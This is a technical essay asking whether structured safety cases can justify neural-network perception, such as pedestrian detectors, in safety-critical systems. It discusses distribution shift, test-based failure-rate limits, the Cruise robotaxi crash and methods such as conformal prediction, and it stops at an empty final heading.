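# Objections that structured arguments cannot justify deep learning in safety-critical roles

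## What an assurance case is and what a safety-critical role demands

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. Operators of railways, warships and nuclear plants write safety cases to show a regulator that a dangerous system is safe enough to operate. Carmakers already use deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, to recognise pedestrians, and engineers have proposed them for steering aircraft and shutting down nuclear reactors. Critics object that no structured argument can justify putting a network in such a role.

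Safety cases spread after accidents such as the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the rail crash at Clapham in London the same year. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, observed that the companies involved had safety standards and some concern for safety, but had failed to show that anyone had thought the dangers through systematically. Operators had previously been able to claim safety by meeting the regulator's detailed rules, but now had to present their own argument.

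Makers of driverless cars now face a similar duty. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulations come close to requiring a safety case. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reported that manufacturers will have to provide structured evidence that a driving system poses no unreasonable risk, along with audited safety management and monitoring in service.

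### Claims, arguments and evidence

The claim is the statement to be justified, the evidence is the observations that bear on it, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Kelly found that people writing safety cases often neglected the argument. They supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident) and left the reader to guess how these related to safety. Even a large set of test results for a neural network therefore needs an argument connecting it to a safety claim before it counts as a safety case.

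An assurance case supports a broad claim with narrower ones. "The plant is safe" might rest on the claims that engineers have identified every serious hazard and that some safeguard controls each of them, and each of these claims needs evidence or further claims to support it. Few of the steps are proofs. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, calls them inductive, meaning that the evidence gives strong reason to believe the claim, but the claim could still be false. Every safety case falls short of proof, so a critic of learned components has to show that the remaining doubt is too large for the component's role.

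In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra prefer deterministic arguments, such as a formal proof that code meets its specification, to probabilistic ones based on reliability testing, and prefer both to qualitative ones, such as compliance with a quality standard. The case for a learned detector relies heavily on probabilistic arguments.

Engineers widely use two notations to draw these arguments. One is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. In a GSN chart, rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how lower goals support a higher one, and circles hold solutions, which are references to evidence. Other shapes mark context, justifications and assumptions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*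 (2021) defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Much of an argument can depend on an assumption written in a single oval, such as "the test images resemble the road". The working group acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that it is true.

Engineers at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people reason in law, science and ordinary life. Toulmin separated the facts behind a claim from the general rule, or warrant, that allows the step from those facts to the claim. In CAE, the argument node holds the warrant and whatever supports it. Rushby finds CAE and GSN similar, apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows. CAE users tend to explain at length why each step holds, while GSN users focus more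 on the overall structure.

The readers of a safety case include the system's developers, independent assessors and certification authorities. Bishop and colleagues say that convincing these readers is partly a social process, and that a valid argument will fail if nobody can follow it.

### How training sets a network's behaviour

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes how engineers produce a learned component, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. For a pedestrian detector, they collect camera images and label the positions of the people in each one. They choose a type of network, which is in effect a long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's output on an image is from the label. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights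 in small steps to reduce the loss. Finally, the engineers test the network on images that were not used in training, and if it makes too many errors, they collect more data or try a different model.

Nobody in this process writes down what a pedestrian looks like. As Ashmore and colleagues put it, the data encode the requirements. If the training images contain no one in a wheelchair, nothing in training pushes the network to detect wheelchair users, though it still might. This is true even if the written specification lists them. In conventional software, a reviewer could look for the rule that covers wheelchair users and notice that it is missing, but the reviewer of a trained network has only weights to inspect, and usually no single weight represents wheelchairs.

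### How rare failures must be

A safety function is a function that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure can directly lead to harm. Engineers judge it against the system's operational domain and operational profile. The domain is the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as road types, weather and speeds, and the profile is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Two cities can lie in the same domain but have different profiles if, for example, far more people walk after dark in one of them.

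Some safety functions act only when something goes wrong. The usual measure for these is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a component fails when it is needed. For functions that act often or continuously, the measure is an hourly failure rate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the dividing line at one demand a year.

Standards group these rates into integrity levels, which set how rare dangerous failures must be and how strict development must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, applies to much industrial machinery and has four levels. Guerra, Butler and George list the bands for functions that act on demand in *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*. Level 1 covers failure probabilities between one in 10 and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level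 4 covers probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For machinery that runs continuously, HSE accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

The same billion-hour figure applies to the worst failures in aviation. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a system failure that would kill several people should have an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years. When a complex system is impossible or impractical to test exhaustively, the FAA lets manufacturers use development assurance, which means strictly controlling how people specify, build and check the system, with more rigour where failure would be worse.

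The car safety standard ISO 26262 has grades from A to D, and its grade D target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. That target does not cover a detector that fails to recognise a person even though its electronics work perfectly. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with such shortfalls, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that it leaves each company to work out how to gather the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

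Nuclear regulators are more cautious about computers in general. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), starts by allowing a claimed failure probability no lower than about three in ten per demand for a computer-based system. Any lower figure needs a robust justification. ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best that current techniques can justify for any single computer-based safety system. Both limits apply to ordinary software that people wrote line by line.

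### A braking example

Suppose a car has a camera, a neural network that detects pedestrians, and a controller that applies the brakes when the network reports a person in the car's path. An encounter is any occasion on which a pedestrian stands in or enters that path. The top claim of the safety case is that, within the operational domain, the detector misses at most one encounter in 10,000. The evidence is a test of 30,000 encounters with no misses. That is about the number needed for 95% confidence in the limit if the test encounters are independent and representative of real ones.

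A target of one miss in 10,000 encounters looks strict when measured per encounter and lax when measured per hour. If each of 100,000 cars has ten encounters a year, a detector exactly at the limit would miss 100 people a year, and whether they were hit would depend on the driver and any other sensors. On the per-demand scale of IEC 61508, the target sits on the border between levels 3 and 4. But HSE uses the hourly scale above one demand a year, so that scale applies here. If each car drives 500 hours a year, the detector misses 2 people per million hours, which only reaches level 1. That is also 200 times the rate that ISO 26262 allows for electronics failures at grade D.

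The closest published counterpart is SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that Borg and colleagues built and ran only in a simulator. Radar detects objects less than four seconds from collision, and a network uses the camera image to decide whether each is a pedestrian. The system is designed only for a narrow set of conditions on rural roads, but its safety case still needed 34 items of evidence. The team allowed the network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. This rate applies to individual camera images, which arrive ten times a second, so it does not translate directly into missed encounters. Misses in successive images are probably not independent, since dark clothing that hides a person in one image tends to hide them in the next. Five misses in a row are therefore probably more likely than the roughly one in 600,000 chance that independence would imply.

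Borg and colleagues also treated "ghost braking", an emergency stop for a pedestrian who is not there, as a potentially fatal hazard. The top claim above does not cover it. A system that braked constantly would satisfy that claim, so a complete safety case would need a second claim limiting false alarms.

Getting from 30,000 clean encounters to the top claim takes at least six supporting claims, and critics dispute every one.

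| | Supporting claim | What critics dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The test encounters have the same frequencies as encounters in real use (the distributional assumption). | Whether any test set can stand for an open and changing road |
| 2 | A run of 30,000 encounters without a miss is enough to support the limit. | Whether testing can reach the rates that safety requires |
| 3 | The network's design and training give a reason, apart from the tests, to expect few faults. | Whether anyone understands a trained network well enough to say so |
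| 4 | The tests and the design evidence together support the top claim better than either does alone. | Whether extra evidence always adds confidence |
| 5 | Authors and reviewers looked hard for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) and dealt with them. | Whether people paid to argue for safety will look hard enough |
| 6 | A learned component is an acceptable choice for this function. | Whether it should hold a safety function at all, even with a guard (a separate component that can override it) |

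The disputes over claims 1 and 2 also arise for conventional software. If the frequencies are wrong, the 30,000 clean results do not represent the actual road, whether the system is a neural network or a hand-written program. ONR also requires a known operational profile for statistical testing of conventional software. Learned components differ most on claim 3, because developers of conventional software can offer a readable design as a second source of confidence. Claim 6 has a precedent too, since ONR expects designers to justify using a computer in a safety system at all.

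### Two theses that critics run together

Some critics hold that today's safety cases for learned components are weak, while others hold that no such case could ever be strong enough. These claims often appear in the same paragraph, but they need different support and lead to different policies.

Examples can show that a particular assurance case is weak. If a reviewer finds that a company tested its detector only in dry weather, the company's case is weak, but the company can respond by testing in the rain. To show that an adequate case is impossible, a critic must show that nobody could supply what is missing, whatever the budget or method. ONR makes no such claim when it refuses figures below one failure in 10,000 demands. It ties that limit to current techniques and allows that advances in software engineering could one day support a lower figure.

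Anyone defending the impossibility thesis also has to specify a failure rate. Showing that no one could justify a network at 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would rule it out of the most critical aircraft functions, but someone might still be able to justify the same network at one failure in 100 demands, as a backup to an attentive driver. Most objections to the braking example start as evidence of weakness, and a critic who wants a permanent ban on learned components also has to argue that no one could justify them at the required failure rate.

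## Whether test data can stand for real operation

The first supporting claim in the braking example is the distributional assumption, that the tests match the frequencies of real use. Critics object that developers cannot verify it. Their argument has three premises:

1. A test result carries over to real use only if the test encounters follow the operational profile.
2. Nobody knows the operational profile of public roads exactly, and it changes over time.
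3. A sample gives no information about the kinds of encounter missing from it.

If all three hold, the safety case depends on a premise that nobody can check, however many tests the developers run.

Premise 1 matters because detectors do better on some kinds of encounter than on others, so their miss rate depends on the mix of encounters. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of pedestrian detectors, reports that they miss people seen from the side more often than people seen from the front or back. People crossing the road often appear side-on to an approaching car, so a test set with too few side views makes a detector look safer than it is.

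Premise 2 describes what Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call an open context. Nobody can specify such an environment fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. They add that the operational domain can shift over time and bring conditions the designers never considered.

The usual way of making a test set supports premise 3. Developers often split one collection of images in two, then train on one part and test on the other. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, warns that such a test can show that a network fits the data but cannot reveal systematic gaps in the collection. For example, if the collection has no images of people in wheelchairs, the test set has none either.

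### Four ways that real use can differ from the tests

Researchers call a difference between test data and real use a distribution shift. Developers can do more about some kinds of shift than others.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of image occurs, while the right answer for each image stays the same | More encounters happen after dark |
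| Label shift | How often each answer is right, while the images within each class look the same as before | A stadium opens, and more of the objects ahead of the car are people |
| Concept shift | The right answer for the same image | Developers decide that riders of electric scooters now count as pedestrians |
| New situation | Something happens that neither training nor testing included | Another car throws a person into the road |

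Covariate shift is the easiest kind of shift to handle, because developers who know how often each condition now occurs can reweight their old results. Suppose a detector misses one person in 50,000 by day and one in 5,000 at night. If a tenth of encounters happen at night, the overall rate is about one in 26,000, well within a target of one in 10,000. If 60% happen at night, the rate is about one in 7,800, and the same detector no longer meets the target.

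Reweighting test data cannot help with kinds of encounter that the test set lacks. It also fails under concept shift, because the old labels are wrong and only new labels can reveal that. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) acknowledges that it dealt mainly with covariate shift and did too little on label and concept shift.

### A kind of encounter that becomes common in winter

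Suppose the detector always misses people in pale coats who walk in the road because snow has covered the pavement. These encounters make up 1 in 100,000 of the encounters from which the developers draw their tests, but 1 in 1,000 of real encounters in winter. The probability that 30,000 random tests include none of them is (1 − 0.00001)^30,000, or about 0.74. The developers would therefore probably see no misses in testing, but in winter these encounters alone would raise the miss rate to 1 in 1,000, ten times the target.

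The imaginary fleet of 100,000 cars has ten encounters per car each year, and a quarter of them might fall in winter. The cars would then miss about 250 people in pale coats each winter, but the target allows only 25 misses of any kind in that time. If the developers had drawn their 30,000 tests from winter roads, they would have expected about 30 encounters with people in pale coats and would almost certainly have noticed the misses.

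The example also shows that premise 3 is too strong as stated. A kind of encounter that never appears in 30,000 random tests probably makes up less than 1 in 10,000 of the test source, but the tests place no limit on how common it is elsewhere. The objection therefore depends on premise 2, and where the tests came from matters more than how many there were.

The harm this gap does also depends on the claimed failure rate. A claim of at most one miss in 100 encounters would still easily hold in winter, because people in pale coats add only a tenth of a percentage point to the miss rate. Developers need to show that the kinds of encounter they have not tested are rare compared with the failure rate they claim, which becomes harder as the claimed rate falls.

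### What a theorem can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error when the data change. They call the distribution that supplied the labelled data the source, S, and the distribution in real use the target, T. For a classifier h, chosen from a class H of possible classifiers, the limit is:

error in use(h) ≤ error on the source(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

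Ordinary testing estimates the error on the source. The divergence, d(S, T), measures how much the two distributions differ in ways that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs, is half the divergence. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so developers can estimate the divergence from raw camera footage. In practice they train another classifier to tell the test images from the road images, and the harder that is, the smaller the divergence.

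The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H could achieve on the source and the target. It is large if the right answers have changed between the two, or if the camera cannot pick out a pale coat against snow. When λ is large, good results on the source are no reason to expect good results in use. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), calculating λ normally takes labelled data from the target, and even a divergence of zero may not be enough for good results there.

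In the winter example, each encounter counts as one input. The error on the source is 0.00001. Half the divergence is 0.00099, the change in frequency of people in pale coats, provided that some pair of networks disagrees on exactly those encounters. λ is zero if some network could detect everyone in both seasons. The three terms then add up to 0.001, the winter miss rate.

Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is much less useful for calculating a real detector's miss rate. It adds a margin for estimating the divergence from a finite sample, and this margin grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the classifiers are. If that dimension is one million, a billion unlabelled images from each distribution still leave a margin of about 0.83, against a target of 0.0001. The detector's actual error may be far below this loose upper limit, so the limit does not show that the detector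 will fail.

The theorem supports the critics on one point. Without labelled data from real use, developers have to assume that λ is small. If they collect and label road footage, they no longer need that assumption for present conditions, and they can measure the error directly. They still need it for future conditions, because they cannot yet collect footage of them.

### How far detectors degrade

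Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them on real images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They scored each detector by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Scores fell by 50% to 63% at night, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. Scores for detecting people fell by 35% to 49% at night. The detector with the best clear-weather score found 55% of the labelled people by day and 36% at night.

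These percentages don't measure how often a car would miss a person entirely, because it sees each person in many successive images and the labels may include people too far away to matter. The clear and adverse images also come from different collections, so the weather may not explain the whole difference. The researchers deliberately kept bad weather out of the training data. Their result shows how much a gap in the data can hurt detection, and a company that knows about the gap can fill it. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) found in *FogDrive* that, in simulated fog, training vehicle detectors on foggy scenes worked better than using software to clear the fog from the images first.

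*Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026), a survey, reports that detectors lose substantial accuracy when they are moved between countries, partly because object sizes, sensors and road layouts differ. Bad weather reduces accuracy further.

### A crash that few test sets would contain

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman stopped partway across a San Francisco street because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The woman entered the robotaxi's lane about 21 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her, but the robotaxi sped up slightly and hit her at 18.6 mph.

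The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Almost as soon as the car stopped, it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure as the cause, and Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical".

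Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that its collision software could lead to a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test drive of a million miles would have had a 1% to 10% chance of including one. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would have 10 to 100 such collisions annually.

The crash only partly supports the objection. Few test sets would contain the whole sequence, but much of it was foreseeable. According to Koopman, the car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and 4.8 seconds before the impact its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not consider that possibility. Engineers could have found the danger without a recording of such a crash by asking what happens when a car in the next lane hits someone. The system that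 responds to collisions also made the mistaken decision to pull over, so the crash involved more than a failure to recognise a person.

A person lying in the road is hard for a learned detector to find. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026), a study of detectors for search and rescue, removed all images of people lying down from the training data. Most detectors' overall scores fell only modestly, but detectors of every design lost almost all ability to find people lying down. Developers who looked only at the overall score would have seen little wrong. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) tested a person detector in simulation and found that unusual poses cut the share of people it detected by about 17 percentage points, only partly because the people appeared smaller in the image.

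### Narrowing the operational domain

The most direct reply is to operate the system only where the developers have tested it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) includes "micro-ODDs", very narrow operational domains, among the ways to reduce how much a safety case depends on learned perception. If the company in the winter example forbids its cars to drive on snow, the developers no longer have to show that the detector works on snow.

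With a restriction of this kind, developers no longer need to represent the excluded conditions in the test data, but they still need the right frequencies within the conditions that remain. To enforce the restriction, the car must also recognise snow reliably, including when it begins to fall halfway through a journey. The Cruise crash happened on an ordinary city street with a 25 mph limit, and Koopman notes that the reports mention no environmental factors as contributing. A narrower domain would have prevented the crash only by excluding streets like that one or driving at night.

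### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A second component could detect inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection) and make the car slow down or stop. The pedestrian detector would no longer need to handle those inputs correctly, but the safety case would need a new assumption that the second component will detect them.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that monitors built from the network itself often fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Some of these monitors check whether an input produces internal features far from those of the training data, and others check whether the network is uncertain about its answer. An unfamiliar input can pass both checks. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between features to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar.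 On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem. A pedestrian detector might similarly mistake a person lying in the road for a bag of rubbish, which is common in its training data.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether a better monitor could exist. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no learning method can succeed at this kind of detection in some settings, though they add that some of the conditions behind their proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) replied in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that several negative results become positive under a weaker standard, non-uniform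 learnability. Broadly, the stricter standard requires one sample size that is enough in every case, while the weaker one lets the required size depend on the case. This helps someone building a monitor more than someone writing a safety case, who cannot tell when the sample is large enough without knowing which case applies.

In the winter example, a monitor would have to catch at least 90% of the people in pale coats, not all of them, to bring the miss rate back to the target. But to show that it does, the developers would need examples of those encounters, which they could also use to retrain the detector.

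### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives any predictor a statistical guarantee by replacing its single answer with a set of possible answers. Developers run the network on labelled calibration examples and score each one, with higher scores where the network's output fits the true label worse. They choose a threshold that nearly all the scores fall below. For a new image, the system keeps every answer whose score is within the threshold, so the set might contain "person", "no person" or both. If the developers allow a failure rate of one in 10,000, they need at least 9,999 calibration encounters. The set will then contain the right answer with a probability of at least 99.99%, and the car can brake whenever the set includes "person".

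Conformal prediction removes every assumption about the network. A badly trained network still meets the guarantee, although its prediction sets will often contain both answers, so the car will brake too often. The guarantee still requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples and the new example together would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new encounter has to come from the same distribution as the calibration encounters, so the method keeps the distributional assumption almost intact.

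*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that resampling a test set to change the proportions of the classes is enough to break the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it need not hold for any particular subgroup. In the winter example, the system could leave "person" out of the set for everyone in a pale coat and still meet the guarantee on the test source.

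Robust versions of the standard guarantees allow for some shift. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) planned the movements of a vehicle among pedestrians and other traffic. They write that the standard guarantees no longer hold once the environment differs from the training data, and they report that their robust version stayed safe under several shifts in a simulator. Robust methods typically assume that the shift stays below a chosen size, rather than that there is no shift. In the winter example the shift in frequencies is 0.00099, so a team that had allowed for 0.0005 would have no valid guarantee.

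The system can also cause the shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that updating a controller's safety margins may change the distribution of later data. For example, pedestrians who learn that a certain car always stops may step out in front of it more often.

### Testable learning

Another line of theory replaces the distributional assumption with a test. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that take labelled training data and unlabelled data from real use. Each algorithm either produces a predictor with a guaranteed limit on its error in use, or rejects the data because it has detected a shift. The guarantee holds however the inputs in use are distributed. If they follow the training distribution, the algorithm accepts with high probability.

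The guaranteed limit still contains λ. If the right answers have changed while the images look the same, the algorithm may accept, and λ then makes the limit too high to be useful. The algorithm needs random samples from the distribution it is testing, so a test on autumn footage gives no guarantee for January. It may also reject a harmless change, which leaves the developers without a guarantee.

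These algorithms are also a long way from certifying a pedestrian detector. They train their own predictor rather than check a network that someone else has built. For networks with a single hidden layer of a particular type, the running time grows manageably. For even a single ReLU, a type of unit common in modern networks, the proven running time on bounded data grows exponentially with the inverse of the permitted error. At a permitted error of one in 10,000, the exponent is on the order of 10,000.

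### Monitoring in service

Developers can also monitor the cars in operation, as the new UN rules for driverless vehicles require. They then don't have to guess the operational profile in advance, and if people label the footage, they can measure what λ only bounds. They still have to assume that the coming months will resemble the recorded ones and that someone will notice missed detections. A detector does not record the people it fails to detect, so developers have to learn of them from another sensor, a human driver or an accident report.

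In the winter example, a fleet of 100,000 cars would miss about three people in pale coats a day, and a company that looked for such misses would soon find the pattern. A fleet of 1,000 would miss two or three in the whole winter, so starting with a small fleet endangers fewer people, but the company learns more slowly. A company can avoid most of this danger by running the detector silently while human drivers control the cars, although their driving may produce different encounters than automated driving would.

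Monitoring led to a correction after the Cruise crash. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations, then recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car still. After two reports of crashes, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. Both the recall and the investigation relied on evidence from people whom the cars had already hit or endangered.

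Some researchers let the network keep adjusting itself on the road. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that this removed about 20% of the increase in collisions under simulated snow. Continued learning creates a new difficulty for the safety case, because the tests were run on an earlier version of the network. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to show that every change such a system might make is safe.

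### Whether conventional software needs the same assumption

Statistical testing of hand-written software also assumes that test inputs are distributed like those in real operation, which is why ONR demands a known operational profile. Adelard observes that similar problems arise when a company relies on a product's past operating record. A critic who thinks an unverified profile rules out every safety case for a learned component would therefore also have to reject failure rates based on statistical testing of conventional software.

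Three differences make the assumption harder to defend for learned components. One is the size of the input space. A reactor protection system may respond to a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, and engineers can calculate from physics how these behave in an accident. No comparable theory exists for how often each kind of scene appears in front of a car.

Conventional software also gives testers a reason to generalise from a few well-chosen inputs, because the code shows which inputs the program treats alike. If it treats all pressures between two thresholds alike, for example, testers can concentrate on pressures near the thresholds. Adelard says that this approach fails for learned components, because testers may be unable to identify the boundaries and because errors can occur far from any boundary. A learned component might give different results for two nearly identical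 people, so tests with the right mix of broad categories, such as "night" and "snow", may still not represent real conditions on the road.

The third difference is that when a learned component's training and test data come from the same collection, one gap in the data can both cause a fault and hide it. Programmers can also make the same mistake in their code and their tests, but a reviewer may still notice the missing rule. Developers of a learned component can reduce the danger by having a separate team collect the test data from different places and seasons, guided by a list of hazards. This makes it more credible that the test data represent real operation, but doesn't prove it, and its value depends on whether the team thought to include cases such as people in pale coats.

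## Whether testing can show the required failure rates

Suppose the pedestrian detector's 30,000 test encounters match real use exactly. The arithmetic then confirms the second supporting claim in the braking example, that 30,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show a miss rate of at most one in 10,000. Critics reply that, by the same arithmetic, no test programme could be long enough to show the stricter rates required in aviation and road safety, and that there is little evidence besides tests that a neural network is reliable.

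### The rule of three

If the detector has probability p of missing the person in each encounter, and encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters in a row without a miss is (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p. The 95% upper limit on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n.

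For a limit of one failure in 10,000 encounters, the exact requirement is 29,956 encounters without a failure, which the braking example rounds to 30,000. A limit of one in 100 requires only about 300. A limit of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation for a single unit.

The imaginary fleet of 100,000 cars encounters a million pedestrians a year, so it would reach 30,000 encounters in 11 days. It drives 50 million hours a year, so it would need 60 years to reach three billion hours. But the company needs its safety case before it sells those cars to customers.

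*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence from such a test means that a detector worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. Passing does not make it 95% probable that the detector meets its limit.

The test can also fail good detectors. One that misses a person in every 30,000 encounters is three times better than the target, but it has only a 37% chance of passing without a miss. For a 90% chance, its true miss rate has to be about one in 285,000. A single miss raises the number of encounters needed to about 47,000, and two misses raise it to about 63,000. Developers also can't simply repeat a failed test with fresh encounters, because a detector exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time and is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts.

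The rule also assumes that tests are independent. Testers learn less from 30 encounters with one person outside one school than from 30 encounters with different people. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies a conservative analysis to doubts about independence and finds, oddly, that a few failures can allow confidence in a vehicle to grow towards certainty. A likely reason is that a long run without failures fits both a safe vehicle and a dangerous one whose failures come in rare clusters, while scattered single failures are evidence against such clusters.

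### The infeasibility results

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, made the critics' argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in about ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

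Butler and Finelli then examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug as they find it and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that runs ten times a second would need a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The trend suggested that 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years, because bugs that rare almost never cause a failure. Developers who test a network, collect more data and retrain it face the same difficulty. Butler and Finelli also rejected running several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities, since nobody could show that the versions fail independently.

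Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could finish in about 16 days. A reactor trip system is somewhat similar, because it seldom has to act and engineers can simulate many accidents quickly, but a camera that takes ten images a second receives inputs too often. Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

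Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby cite them for a simple form of the result, that after n hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n failure-free hours is about 50–50. One way to derive this is to treat every failure probability as equally likely before testing. The chance of surviving m more demands after n without failure is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n and about one eleventh when m is ten times n. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding evidence of good engineering raises the reliability assessors can show, but not enough to reach the most extreme targets.

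In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for driverless cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may expect driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing that would take 27.5 billion or 275 billion miles without a death.

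These calculations don't depend on what is inside the system, so on their own they count equally against hand-written flight software.

### How conventional software escapes

Airliners nevertheless carry software whose worst failures must occur less than once in a billion hours. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that Western aviation regulators rely on development assurance and do not ask for statistical evidence about software faults. ONR asks for evidence that the developers produced the software well and that independent checks, including statistical tests, support confidence in it.

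In both industries, assessors start the tests with prior confidence from reading requirements, reviewing the design and proving properties of the code. Fault-free software never fails, so the probability that software is fault-free is also a minimum probability that it will never fail. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, describe a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. For 90% assurance that it never fails, an assessor relying on failure rates has to show a rate of one failure in 100,000 demands, which takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who can justify 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults already has that assurance.

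That confidence might rest on the record of similar products by the same developers, or on how many faults their checks usually catch. Both are uncertain, because a past product that never failed may still contain a fault. Expensive software has also gone into service with serious faults. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), they add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong an assessment can be.

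### Conservative Bayesian inference

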